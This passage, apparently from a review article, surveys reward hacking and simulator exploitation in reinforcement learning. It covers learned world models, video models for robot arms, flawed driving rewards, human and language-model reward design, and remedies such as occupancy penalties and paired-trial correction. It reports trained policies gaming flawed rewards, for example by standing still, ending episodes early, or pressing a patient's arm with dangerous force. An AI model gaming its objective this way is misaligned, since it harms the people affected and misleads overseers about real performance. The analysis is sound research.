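Singh then fine-tuned the released simulator on data from the physics model, to bring it closer to the system in which the policies would be tested. All 18 fine-tuned copies predicted that system better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, but policies trained in 13 of them failed. At the original learning rate, twenty updates to the network were enough to cause this failure.

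A copy counts as a failure here if most of the policies trained in it scored below 0.15 on a walking score, which drops as the robot departs from its commanded speed and is zero after a fall. Standing still scores 0.07, and the developers' policy scores 0.94. Singh introduced this score because an earlier measure, the training reward computed in the physics model, also had a reward gap. By that measure, two badly damaged simulators ranked third and fourth out of nine because their policies stood still and never fell.

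Singh ranked the simulators by running a trusted policy in each one and measuring how closely it followed its commanded speed. The policy came from the developers and already walked well in the physics model. This method ranked the simulators best, with a correlation of about 0.8 between its ranking and how well newly trained policies walked. The ranking by eight-step error had a correlation of about −0.4, and the three simulators with the lowest eight-step error all produced policies that failed.

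Singh has no settled explanation of why better prediction gave worse policies. Tests on recorded movements may miss states that a policy reaches while it is learning. Alternatively, errors over longer periods may matter more, since only two of the 18 copies improved on the original at 100 steps. But a simulator trained from scratch on six million steps of physics data beat the original at 100 steps, and the developers' policy still fell in 39% of the episodes simulated there, whereas it never fell in the original.

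The audit is careful but limited. Singh carried it out alone, without a robot, and used a home-built physics model in place of the real world. The policies had so little training that even the best in the main comparison fell in 31–45% of episodes. The main statistical tests, which Singh specified in advance, did not settle whether any measure of a simulator predicts how its policies will walk. The result for the trusted policy comes from a secondary test in which all the simulators descend from one original, so the test may only detect how much each copy differs from that original. A team building its first simulator may also have no trusted policy to run.

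### Penalties for disagreement

A common precaution is to train several networks on the same data and reduce the reward wherever their predictions differ:

penalised reward = reward − λ × disagreement

The designer chooses the weight λ of the penalty on disagreement between the networks. Networks tend to agree where they had plenty of data and differ where they have to extrapolate, so the penalty should keep the policy near familiar states. It can't expose an error that all the networks share. For example, five networks trained on recordings without falls may all predict that a stumbling robot will stay upright.

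A later version of the Robotic World Model uses this penalty, with five sets of outputs on one shared network. In Singh's audit, disagreement ranked errors well, with a correlation of 0.90 after 100 steps, but greatly underestimated their size. To cover 68% of the actual outcomes, it would have to be 6.6 times as large after one step and 31 times as large after 100. Increasing the penalty weight λ can correct a constant factor, but not one that grows during the rollout.

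The penalty can also be too strong. In a simulator that Singh trained from scratch, imagined episodes shrank over 2,000 training updates from 228 steps to one. The policy had learned to end its episodes immediately because the penalty outweighed any reward for walking.

As a simplified example, suppose walking earns one point a step, the penalty weight λ is 1, and ending the episode loses no points. In the released simulator, the disagreement averaged 0.46 while the developers' policy walked, which would leave 0.54 points a step, so longer walks would earn more. In the simulators trained from scratch, it averaged at least 1.08, so walking would lose at least 0.08 points a step and the best policy would be the one that stops soonest. The penalty was meant to reduce the simulator gap, but here it made the reward wrong.

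*HaWMPO* (2026) uses a related signal for robot arms. A separate network estimates how unreliable each imagined rollout is, and training uses this estimate to limit how much the simulator's errors affect the policy.

### Training the simulator against the policies that will use it

In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri treat simulator training as a game between two players. One player chooses the policy with the largest difference between simulated and true return, and the other adjusts the simulator to make that largest difference as small as possible. Ordinary training instead minimises the average prediction error.

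Their guarantee starts from the effect of a single bad prediction. If the simulator puts the robot slightly in the wrong place, the predicted future return changes by at most L times the distance, where L measures how sharply the return varies with position. Adding up these changes over a discounted rollout gives:

largest return gap ≤ γ × L × (largest total discounted prediction error of any policy)

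In an invented example, γ is 0.99, L is 10 points per metre, and every prediction is wrong by one millimetre. The total discounted error is 0.1 metres, so no policy's return can be wrong by more than about one point. If a policy can stay in a region where the predictions are wrong by five centimetres, the total is five metres and the bound rises to about 50 points, even if that region is so rare in the data that it hardly affects the average error.

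The method trains a network, called a critic, to distinguish real next states from the simulator's predictions. It also trains a data-gathering policy, which earns reward for reaching real states where the critic finds large differences. The simulator then trains on the data this policy collects, and the cycle repeats. Dann, Mansour and Mohri prove that if both players learn well enough, their averaged choices approach an equilibrium of a slightly modified game.

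The guarantee still depends on how well the data cover the states the policy visits. If a policy spends half its time in states that make up 1% of the data, the bound based on average error is fifty times looser than for a policy that visits states as often as they appear in the data. If a policy can reach states with no data, the guarantee no longer holds. The bound in *Correlated Proxies* has the same weakness when a policy does something the base policy never did.

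Dann, Mansour and Mohri tested the method on simulated tasks, with a physics engine standing in for the real system. In five tasks, prediction error in difficult regions, such as contacts and joint limits, was 1.55 to 2.2 times lower than with ordinary training. In the pendulum task, the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076 as accuracy shifted towards the difficult regions. The ordinary simulators were trained only on the initial data, which under-represented those regions, so some of the improvement may come simply from better data.

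Another experiment gave both methods a million steps in the physics engine. The researchers then trained new policies using only the finished simulators. Policies from the new method's simulators came close to the best possible return in all four tasks, which involved poles, a pendulum and a jointed arm, while policies from the ordinarily trained simulators failed in three.

These tasks are simple, and the method has not yet been tested on a real robot. Collecting a million steps at 50 steps a second would take about five and a half hours, during which the data-gathering policy would steer the robot toward situations the simulator predicts worst. On a walking robot, this could well cause repeated falls.

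### Video world models for robot arms

Many recent learned simulators for robot arms generate video. A network takes the current camera images and a sequence of arm movements, and predicts the images the cameras would record next. It doesn't provide object positions, so another network often judges from the images whether the task has succeeded.

The learned simulator can inflate the score by generating video of successes that would not happen in reality, which adds to the simulator gap. The judging network can also inflate it by counting failures as successes, which adds to the reward gap.

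Video models often turn failed attempts into successes. *WorldGuide* (2026) attributes this to training on expert demonstrations alone, and *VLAW* (2026) likewise blames data dominated by successes. *DreamTrue* (2026) measured the effect on three two-armed tasks, with a physics simulator providing the true outcomes. People labelled the generated videos, so no judging network affected the results. For the ordinary video models used as a comparison, the fitted relationship was:

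imagined success = 0.919 × true success + 8.7 percentage points

A policy with a true success rate of 10% would appear to succeed 18% of the time in the video models, while one with a true rate of 90% would appear to succeed 91% of the time. The movements came from existing policies that had not trained inside these models, so this inflation is ordinary error rather than reward hacking. *DreamTrue*'s own model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

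A video model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations can still generate realistic failures. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) shows examples from one such model, including an arm stopping short of its target.

*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of exploitation on a physical arm. A robot handled objects for 30 hours with little supervision, following varied instructions from a language model. Its many missed grasps, slips and collisions became training data for a video model. The model's predictions for 18 existing policies had a correlation of 0.88 with their success rates on the real arm.

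Yin and colleagues took policies trained on fewer than ten demonstrations and improved them by reinforcement learning inside a video model, which raised their real success rates by up to 65%. When they used a video model trained on human demonstrations instead, the gains were smaller and training became unstable. The policy began to exploit failures that the video model did not detect, and its real success rate fell.

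The comparison used the same training method but different amounts of data, because the researchers had collected only six hours of demonstrations. It covered two tasks, with 20 real trials for each saved version of a policy, so a success rate of 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. But real success fell as the policy trained, which is stronger evidence of exploitation than a poor correlation would be.

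Tests on existing policies can miss this problem. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between imagined and real success for six policies, each tested in the same 90 situations. None of the six had trained inside the video model, and policies that had might reveal larger errors, as with the Habitat replica.

### Keeping the simulator up to date with the policy

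A video model can also become less reliable as the policy improves. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) explains that an updated policy makes different mistakes from those in the data used to fit the video model. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observed this while training policies for LIBERO, the robot-arm benchmark. Success in the video model kept rising while success in LIBERO's physics simulator lagged behind. They then retrained the video model on rollouts from the improved policy, and the gap narrowed.

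In the control experiment, the source of the data mattered more than the amount. The table gives average success over two groups of LIBERO tasks.

| Rollouts used to train the video model | Success after policy training |
|---|---|
| 1,500 from the starting policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 from the starting policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 from the starting policy and 1,000 from the improved policy | 82.5% |

The method also raised average success on two physical arms, from 51.1% to 80.0% on one and from 15.5% to 28.9% on the other, with 90 trials per policy on each arm. An earlier method that trained policies in a video model without these precautions reached 64.5% and 18.9%. Training in an imperfect simulator can therefore improve a policy even if its simulated scores are too high. In *World-Gymnast* (2026), policies trained in a video model performed better in the real world than policies trained in the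 physics simulator SIMPLER.

### Learned rewards inside learned simulators

The network that judges success produces a larger share of false rewards when the policy is weak. Suppose it recognises 90% of successful runs but credits 10% of failures. If a policy succeeds in 10 of 100 imagined runs, the network credits nine successes and nine failures, so half of the rewards are false. If the policy succeeds in 80 runs, the network credits 72 successes and only two failures. A stricter network that recognises 70% of successes and credits 1% of failures would give the weak policy seven correct rewards and about one false one. *VLAW* includes a setting that makes its judging network stricter.

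More detailed rewards can speed up learning without improving the final result. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues compared a small network, which labels each generated image as a success or failure, with a larger one, which grades progress from 0 to 10. The larger network helped early in training, but final success was similar with both, and rollouts were about three times slower with the larger one.

Yin and colleagues also rewarded progress. At each step, the policy's reward is the change in a network's estimate of how much of the task is complete. If the arm moves a carrot towards a bowl and then takes it away again, the gain and the loss almost cancel, as they do with potential-based shaping. However, the policy can still exploit errors in the estimate. If the network overestimates progress from an image of the carrot hovering above the bowl, the policy earns reward for reaching that position,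 just as the policies trained on Robometer earned reward for opening the wrong drawer.

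## Reviews of published reward functions and studies of the people who write them

Researchers can get an idea of how often engineers write faulty rewards by reviewing a whole body of published rewards or by watching people write new ones. Case reports and planted faults can't show this. Reviews and observational studies have both found serious faults in more than half of the rewards they tested.

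### Nineteen papers on self-driving cars

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive cars. They included all 13 they could find at leading robotics and machine learning venues and added six from venues that specialise in automated driving. They arbitrarily chose ten for closer study and wrote to the researchers for missing details.

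They then applied eight simple checks. Failing any of the first four in the table indicates a fault in the reward, while failing any of the others is only a warning.

| Check | What counts as failing | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Pays for a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that this is harmless | 13 of 19 papers pay for a way of driving, and 2 more arguably do |
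| Order of preference | Ranks a crash above staying parked | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | Accepts more crashes than people would | 9 of 9 |
| Learnable loophole | A trained policy misbehaves in a way the reward encourages | One mild case |
| Missing outcome | Ignores something that matters, such as passenger comfort | Not counted |
| Redundant outcome | Counts the same outcome twice | Not counted |
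| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjusted the reward until the policy looked good | 8 of 8 whose designers described the process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem's definition | 9 of 10 |

The shaping terms include penalties for changing lanes and for leaving the centre of the lane. Staying in the centre of one lane usually goes with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Eight of the ten closely studied papers had terms like these, and none separated them from the reward for outcomes or offered a guarantee like that of potential-based shaping.

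### The crash rate a reward accepts

The checks on preference and risk compare three trips. In one the car stays parked, in another it drives well until it crashes halfway, and in the third it arrives safely. Knox and colleagues could calculate the returns for nine of the ten rewards. (Collisions appeared to be impossible in the tenth task.)

The simplest example is a 2018 controller for crossing road junctions. Its reward is −0.01 for every 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume a 20-metre crossing that takes four seconds, with a limit of 20 seconds:

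parked: 100 × (−0.01) = −1
crash halfway: 10 × (−0.01) − 10 = −10.1
safe arrival: 20 × (−0.01) + 1 = 0.8

This reward passes the preference check, because staying parked scores higher than crashing. To find the risk it accepts, let p be the share of trips that end safely. Driving and staying parked are worth the same when:

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

The solution is p = 0.835, or about five safe trips for every crash. Including the half trip that ends in the crash, this is about 5.6 × 20 ≈ 110 metres per collision. If the car travels farther than that between collisions, the reward is higher for driving than for staying parked.

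Under the strictest of the nine rewards, a crash every 1.02 kilometres is acceptable. Knox and colleagues compare this with a rough estimate of one crash every 2,000 kilometres for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The human figures include only police-reported crashes, but unreported bumps are unlikely to explain a 2,000-fold difference. One of the nine rewards was written for a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply.

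The calculation leaves out discounting, although most of the papers used it in training. Applying the junction controller's discount factor of 0.99 per step changes the accepted rate only from one crash every 110 metres to about one every 145 metres.

Seven reward functions fail even the preference check, usually because they reward speed or distance at every step. One 2019 controller for roundabouts gains 5 points per tenth of a second at the speed its function rewards most and loses 10 for a collision, which is only what it gains in a fifth of a second at that speed. A car that crashes halfway gains 601.5 points, while one that stays parked loses 50.

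### Why a failed check is not an exploited reward

The same roundabout reward gives 1,225 points for a safe arrival. A crash ends the trip and any further reward, so a policy that can drive safely still scores much higher by doing so. The reward is hackable because it ranks crashing and staying parked in the wrong order, but training favors neither if it can find a policy that scores higher, so the trained policy may not exploit the flaw.

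Low collision penalties can still affect a well-trained policy when it has to trade safety against time. In the junction example, waiting another five seconds lowers the reward by 0.25 points, and crashing instead of arriving safely lowers it by 10.9. Waiting increases the expected reward only if it reduces the chance of a crash by more than 2.3 percentage points. A policy that raises its crash risk by 2 percentage points to save five seconds is therefore optimising this reward correctly.

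Designers have a practical reason to keep the collision penalty low. For the junction reward to require 2,000 kilometres per crash, the penalty would have to be about 180,000 points, compared with a reward of 1 point for arriving. With a penalty that large, an untrained policy that crashes constantly would probably learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty as driving improves.

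Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the trained policies' behavior. In one mild case, the car in the racing game kept to the middle of the track because doing so earned reward, and this made it slower. They suspect that trial and error had already removed anything worse, since a designer who sees a car driving in circles changes the reward. Such fixes would leave subtler faults in place.

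The review also gives little reason to think that the faulty rewards inflated published scores. Only three of the eight closely studied papers with shaping terms reported the return. Most compared policies by other measures, which a faulty reward can't inflate directly.

A later survey, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards. It describes the eight checks as hard to apply, because nobody can work out by hand every bad behaviour that a driving reward might encourage.

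### Rewards tuned to one learning method

Trial and error is common outside driving too. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experienced practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward by trial and error. To study the consequences, the researchers used a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. A simulated creature can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The true objective is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry.

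In the simulated world used by Booth and colleagues, a reward function is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They tested 5,196 reward functions with Q-learning, training ten programs on each. They then ranked the functions by how well the programs did on the true objective, and repeated the process with different learning settings.

The rankings of reward functions under discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 hardly agreed, with a rank correlation of only 0.07. Ignoring ties, the two settings put a pair of reward functions in the same order about 54% of the time. Chance differences between runs probably explain some of the disagreement, but not all of it. In 1,000 new runs, one reward function averaged about 94,000 fed steps over training with a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 with 0.99.

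Changing the learning method had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues tested 107 reward functions with four methods, and the correlations between the methods' rankings of these functions ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one reward function, the creature was fed for 232,055 steps under one method and 107 under another. They had picked this case for its large difference. In 30 new runs the difference shrank, as the optimiser's curse predicts, but it was still large, with averages of about 139,000 and 15,000 steps.

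If designers tune a reward function while using one learning method, a comparison based on that reward can favour that method. The winning score may be genuine, but it is weaker evidence of the method's merit than it appears to be.

### Watching people write rewards

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people an hour to train the best creature they could. Participants chose the reward, the learning method and its settings, and earned a bonus if their final choices ranked in the top ten. To check each final reward, the researchers computed a near-optimal policy for it and compared that policy with one computed for the true objective. This rules out failures of learning as a cause, so any shortfall comes from the reward and the participant's discount factor.

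When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. Only 14 also passed when the food and water were in opposite corners, so 53% failed to describe the task in at least one layout. These failures are stronger evidence than a failed check on a driving reward, because here the best policy for the written reward does the task badly.

Participants went wrong mainly because they judged each situation separately and ignored how rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the order of the values looks sensible.

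Suppose the food is nine steps away and the creature happens to arrive without becoming thirsty. It earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 points on the way and about 10 while it eats for ten steps, then loses 9 walking back thirsty. The trip earns 3.7 points over 28 steps, while staying at the water earns 28 × 0.3 = 8.4, so the creature stays there and never eats.

Of the participants, 83% reasoned about situations in this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Almost all (97%) added rewards for intermediate progress, although every available learning method could learn from the true objective alone.

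The study also reports that 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfitted their reward to a learning method. This figure is less convincing because it counts anyone who had discarded a reward that later beat their final choice by 20,000 fed steps under at least one of three standard methods. That margin is only 2% of the million training steps, and with several discarded rewards and three methods, some participants could meet the criterion by chance.

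Most participants were students, seven of them undergraduates, so the percentages may not apply to working engineers. Engineers have more time and can watch the machine, but their tasks are much harder than choosing four numbers for a grid.

### Rewards written by language models

Researchers now often use language models to write and revise reward functions, as in DrEureka and its widely used predecessor, Eureka. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such systems, including these two. None of the 12 it lists with a feedback loop ranks rewards by results on a physical robot. Eight rank them by the benchmark's own score, one by ratings from a model that processes video, and one by a language model's preferences, while two do no ranking.

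Two of the researchers checked the benchmark scores by watching the policies. Their ratings of whether a task was complete agreed well with the scores for simple arm tasks (correlation 0.78) but poorly for robots that assist patients (0.36) and for humanoids (0.26). Of 67 policies trained to make a humanoid walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Hand-written policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned similar scores, so the benchmark's own reward was also at fault. A robot trained to scratch a patient's itch scored well too, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

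The sample was small, with two raters and nine policies. An unnatural gait is not always a failure, but a force that would injure the patient clearly is, and such a force is hard to see on video.

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) measured both success and how well the behaviour followed the instructions. On four humanoid tasks, rewards written by Eureka scored 0.47 out of 1 for following instructions, and the benchmark's human-written rewards scored 0.25. In one task, the humanoid was supposed to push a package to a target, but Eureka's reward led it to throw the package instead. The paper's own system, which gives the language model a critique of each video, scored 0.70. The scoring may have favoured this system, because the model that assigned the scores, also from simulated video, came from the same company as the system's critic.

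Models that score video can miss obvious failures. *RoboReward* (2026) shows a real robot failing to grasp a drawer handle. The drawer stays shut, yet a leading model built for robotics gives the attempt the highest possible score.

The quality of the formulas also depends on the language model and its instructions. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a small model write reward formulas for grid worlds in a single attempt. In a task that involves finding a key and opening a door, one formula gave 0.02 points for every step forward, so the program walked in circles and completed the task about 5% of the time. The model's formulas led to an average success rate of 58% on this task. With fuller instructions the average was 79%, and two stronger models reached 91% and 99.5%.

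Wang and colleagues also tested an automatic warning for high reward combined with low success. It gave false alarms on running tasks, which have no success signal, because success was always recorded as zero. The language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

These studies show that rewards written by language models can beat human-written ones on success and still produce unwanted behaviour, but none gives an overall fault rate for such rewards. The usual check is another score from the same simulator. DrEureka's trials on a real four-legged robot are an exception, but they took place after the system had chosen its reward.

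### Controllers in service

None of this evidence comes from controllers in regular use in vehicles, buildings or factories. The closest case is the controller that strained the fusion reactor's coils, in an experiment that physicists were monitoring.

Public records of deployed machines are poorly suited to finding faults in reward functions. California, for example, requires developers of self-driving cars to report collisions and every time the automated system switches off or a safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues point out that the distance per takeover calculated from these reports doesn't account for the difficulty of the route or the version of the software. It also can't be used to tell whether a bad reward function caused the takeover, or whether a learned policy was in control.

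Companies also have good reason to test policies before release but little reason to publish the ones they reject. If trial and error removes blatant loopholes from the reward functions in research papers, commercial testing should remove even more before deployment. The remaining faults would probably be hard to recognise. Suppose a heating controller's reward includes the temperature at one sensor, and the controller keeps that spot warm while the rest of the room stays cold. The building's staff may well move the sensor and record the problem as bad placement, so nobody would report a reward fault. A lack of published cases is therefore weak evidence that such faults are rare in service.

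## Trials of remedies and checks

One way to test a suspected cause is to remove it. If an exploit inflates a score, blocking it should bring the score and the intended result closer together. Most remedies also change other things, such as how cautious the policy is, so an improvement doesn't always show what was wrong.

### Penalising unfamiliar situations

*Correlated Proxies* proposes a remedy for the reward gap. Training maximises the proxy return minus a penalty for departing from the states and actions that a base policy visits:

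penalised return = proxy return − λ × √χ²

Here χ² is the same divergence as in the paper's theorem, and the theorem suggests setting λ to σ_proxy × √(1 − r²). The penalty is therefore larger when the proxy tracks the true reward less closely. In the invented example used to explain the theorem, r was 0.8 and two policies each raised the proxy return by two standard deviations. The first had a χ² of about 5.8 and the second about 24, so their penalised gains are about 0.55 and −0.95. The base policy scores zero, so training would move to the first policy but not to the second.

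Counting every visit is impossible in a large environment, so the method trains a second network, called a discriminator, to tell the current policy's states and actions from the base policy's. The discriminator's output gives an estimate of how many times as often the current policy visits each state and action as the base policy does. The method subtracts a penalty proportional to this ratio from the reward, and alternates between training the policy and training the discriminator.

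A simpler penalty, common in training language models, compares only the actions that the two policies would choose in the same state. It can miss small changes that add up, as with the controller that gave slightly too little insulin at each step. The table compares the two penalties on a scale where 0% is the base policy's true reward and 100% is the true reward of a policy trained directly on it.

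| Environment | Penalty on actions only | Penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 73% | 84% |
| Epidemic | 0% | 11% |
| Glucose | −8% | 86% |
| Tomato watering | 14% | 124% |

In the tomato task, a robot is meant to water plants, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear to be watered. The result exceeds 100% because training on the true reward did not find the best policy.

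The fifth environment is a language model. A small network scores its answers to give the proxy reward, and a larger one gives the true reward. Each answer counts as a single action, so the two penalties are equivalent. The true reward fell from 16.4 to 9.2 without a penalty and rose to 16.9 with one.

Training on the proxy alone left the policy worse than the base policy in all five environments, and adding the penalty on states and actions left it better in all five. This is good evidence that unfamiliar situations caused the losses. However, these results use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward in each environment, and a team with only a proxy could not identify that strength.

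The penalty can also limit improvement. In the epidemic trial, the best variant tested recovered only about 21% of the possible gain. Much of the rest may have required behaviour far from the base policy, and the penalty suppresses such behaviour whether or not it is harmful.

### Training for the worst plausible objective

Liu and colleagues keep the idea of a reference policy but don't rely on one proxy. They consider every reward function whose correlation with the proxy is r on the reference policy's visits, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. If g is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the worst possible true gain is:

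r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

For the two policies in the example, this gives about 0.79 and −1.10. The bound in *Correlated Proxies* is slightly more pessimistic, at 0.69 and −1.19. The values differ because raising the proxy return requires some departure from the reference policy, and the g² term removes this required departure from the penalty.

The table gives average true rewards, with higher values better. The reference policies do the same job as the base policies above.

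| Environment | Reference policy | *Correlated Proxies* method | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Epidemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Tomato watering | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

Worst-case training beat the reference policy in all five environments, but the earlier method earned more true reward in three of them. Worst-case training had the advantage in the worst case. In traffic, its policy could do at most 268 standard deviations worse than the reference policy, compared with about 19,600 for the earlier method. These figures exclude situations that the reference policy never visits, where no bound applies. The worst-case figures for worst-case training were still negative in all five environments, so none of its policies was guaranteed to improve on the reference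 policy.

The stronger assumption that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration, can provide a guarantee because it leaves fewer possible objectives to protect against. Under this assumption, the worst-case gain was 0.20 standard deviations in traffic and 0.65 in the epidemic task. When Liu and colleagues added the features that the proxy had left out, the figures fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The guarantee therefore held only if the designer's list of features was complete.

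The tomato task most directly tests whether blocking an exploit closes the reward gap, because its proxy is the true reward plus the sprinkler bonus. The reference policy scored 6.37 on the proxy and 5.96 on the true reward. After training with either method, the proxy and true rewards were identical, so the policies were no longer collecting the bonus.

A policy with a larger gap between proxy and true reward can still be the better policy. In the epidemic task, the version that assumed known features scored −5.9 on the proxy and −9.9 on the true reward. Its four-point gap was the largest of any method tested on that task, but its true reward was also the highest.

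Both methods need a reference policy that already behaves acceptably and a value for r, and a poor choice of r can undo the benefit. In the traffic task, worst-case training beat the reference policy at r = 0.3 and 0.4 but did worse at the other six values tested between 0.1 and 0.8. Liu and colleagues chose 0.3 because it gave the best worst-case return, a rule that does not use the true reward.

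Keeping a walking robot close to its existing gait is a reasonable restriction if the aim is smoother walking, but a poor one if the aim is running. Neither method corrects the simulator, but staying near a reference policy that already works on hardware may also keep training away from movements that the simulator models badly.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

A penalty can also target a known loophole, as Osei's did when it charged the cleaning robot for using rugs. For unknown loopholes, Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, uses disagreement as a warning and needs no reference policy. The learning program chooses actions by this score:

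score = average estimated return ÷ [1 + λ × (α × model disagreement + β × annotator disagreement)]

The first kind of disagreement is among five separate estimates of the return, and the second is among three simulated people who rate the reward. The designer sets λ, α and β.

Singha tested the method in grid worlds with trap cells that earn proxy reward but lower the true return. In a ten-by-ten grid with three traps, there were 274 trap visits over the last 100 episodes with the method, compared with about 4,290 with a standard method, a 94% reduction.

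In another comparison, the average proxy return fell from 57.8 to 9.1 and the average true return rose from −19.8 to −4.0. Singha reports that the gap between them shrank from 77.6 to 3.2, but the averages imply a final gap of at least 13.1. The gap is much smaller by either figure, but the true return is still negative, and a program that never moved would also avoid the traps.

The test also favoured the method, because Singha programmed one simulated annotator to find the traps mildly attractive and another to rate them erratically, so the annotators disagreed exactly where the reward was wrong. Without using annotator disagreement, the program made about four trap visits, compared with about zero for the full method and 16 for the baseline. Disagreement between the return estimates therefore accounted for much of the reduction. Like the disagreement penalties in learned simulators, it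 can't reveal an error that all the estimates share.

The results on simulated robots are harder to interpret. On a two-legged walker, standard methods reached a return of about 350, while the new method stayed near 110. Singha treats 110 as the level of stable walking because a separate policy, trained with a penalty for jerky joints, averaged 108. Return alone can't show whether the policies that scored 350 were exploiting the physics or simply walking faster.

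### Improving the simulator and tolerating its errors

Remedies for the simulator gap either make the simulator more accurate or train the policy to cope with its errors. System identification means estimating the simulator's parameters from real measurements, and Aljalbout and colleagues describe it as crucial to successful transfer in navigation, locomotion and manipulation. Engineers match delays and control rates as well as masses and friction. They increasingly repeat the process, using recordings from each round of real tests to adjust the simulator before retraining. In Rizvi and Tomar's pendulum experiment, which supports this approach, measuring the pendulum improved the return far more than randomising over a wide range did.

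When a simulator's equations are wrong, for example because they treat a flexible arm as rigid, engineers can train a network to correct its predictions. If the simulator predicts that a joint will turn 10 degrees and a recording shows 9, the network learns a correction of −1 degree for that situation. Aljalbout and colleagues cite uses in modeling contact, soft robot arms and the aerodynamics of fast drones. The correction is a learned model too, so a policy trained with it may still find situations that the recordings don't cover and exploit the errors there.

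Engineers can also make the real system easier to simulate by choosing motors with short, consistent delays, using depth images instead of colour ones, and running the same control software in the simulator and on the robot.

Legged locomotion has a strong record of transfer from simulation to real robots. Policies trained in thousands of parallel simulations have let four-legged robots cross difficult terrain, and more recent ones control two-legged robots. Drones with simulator-trained policies have beaten human champions in races. A walking robot's fall is usually obvious, so these are convincing demonstrations that the gap between simulation and reality can often be managed.

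Successful demonstrations on robots don't show that the simulated scores were accurate. As Aljalbout and colleagues point out, a policy can succeed on a robot despite a poor simulator if it tolerates the simulator's errors. Published demonstrations also over-represent successes, so they don't reveal how often transfer fails. Walking may be easier to transfer than handling objects, which depends more on contact details that simulators tend to simplify.

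Successful transfer after domain randomisation, as in Muratore and colleagues' hardware trials, doesn't show that the controller was originally exploiting the simulator. Correcting one known fault, such as sliding in Habitat, tests this more specifically.

Testing a controller in a second simulator takes no robot time, and in Singh's audit it exposed the falls. It is most useful when the two simulators make different approximations.

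### Estimating real performance from paired trials

A team may not need to remove the simulator gap if it can measure it. The paired-trial correction of Badithela and colleagues also gives a confidence interval for real performance, in five steps:

1. Draw scenes at random from the conditions of interest, and build a simulated copy of each.
2. Run the policy in every simulated scene.
3. Choose some of the scenes at random and run the policy there on the robot.
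4. Give each scene a corrected value. For a scene without a real trial, this is the simulated result. For a scene with one, add the real result minus the simulated result, multiplied by the total number of scenes and divided by the number of real trials.
5. Average the corrected values, and compute an interval from their spread.

The cup example had 1,000 simulated scenes and 50 real trials, so the multiplier is 20. A cup that stands in simulation but falls in reality gets a value of 1 − 20 = −19. If this happens 15 times and every other pair agrees, the average is (700 − 15 × 20) ÷ 1,000, or 40%.

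The width of the interval depends on how well the simulator predicts individual scenes. The table gives two invented sets of results, each with 35 simulated successes and 20 real ones in the 50 repeated scenes. The margins use the usual large-sample approximation for a 95% interval.

| Results in the 50 repeated scenes | Useful simulator | Useless simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Success in both | 20 | 13 |
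| Success in simulation only | 15 | 22 |
| Success on the robot only | 0 | 7 |
| Failure in both | 15 | 8 |
| Estimated real success rate | 40% ± 12.7 points | 40% ± 19.1 points |

The 50 real trials alone would give 40% ± 13.6 points. Adding the useful simulator makes the estimate about as precise as 57 real trials would, while adding the useless one makes it less precise than the real trials alone. Running 10,000 simulated scenes instead of 1,000 would hardly change either margin, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the 50 differences.

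Badithela and colleagues use a stricter calculation that is valid for any number of trials. For each possible success rate, an imaginary gambler bets on the results at odds that would be fair if that rate were correct. If the gambler's money grows tenfold, they reject that rate. The chance of rejecting the correct rate is at most 10%, so the remaining rates form a 90% interval.

They tested the method on a robot arm that picked up and placed toy kitchen objects, using 60 paired trials. For a policy trained on a single task, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.72. Adding 700 simulated scenes narrowed the interval from 0.187 to 0.160 on a scale from 0 to 1, which reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. For a more general policy tested from four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%. When they left out the hardest position,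 the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulator no longer helped.

The guarantee assumes that all the scenes come from the same random draw. In the experiment, the real objects came from a collection of about 120 and the additional simulated ones from an online library, so the assumption held only approximately.

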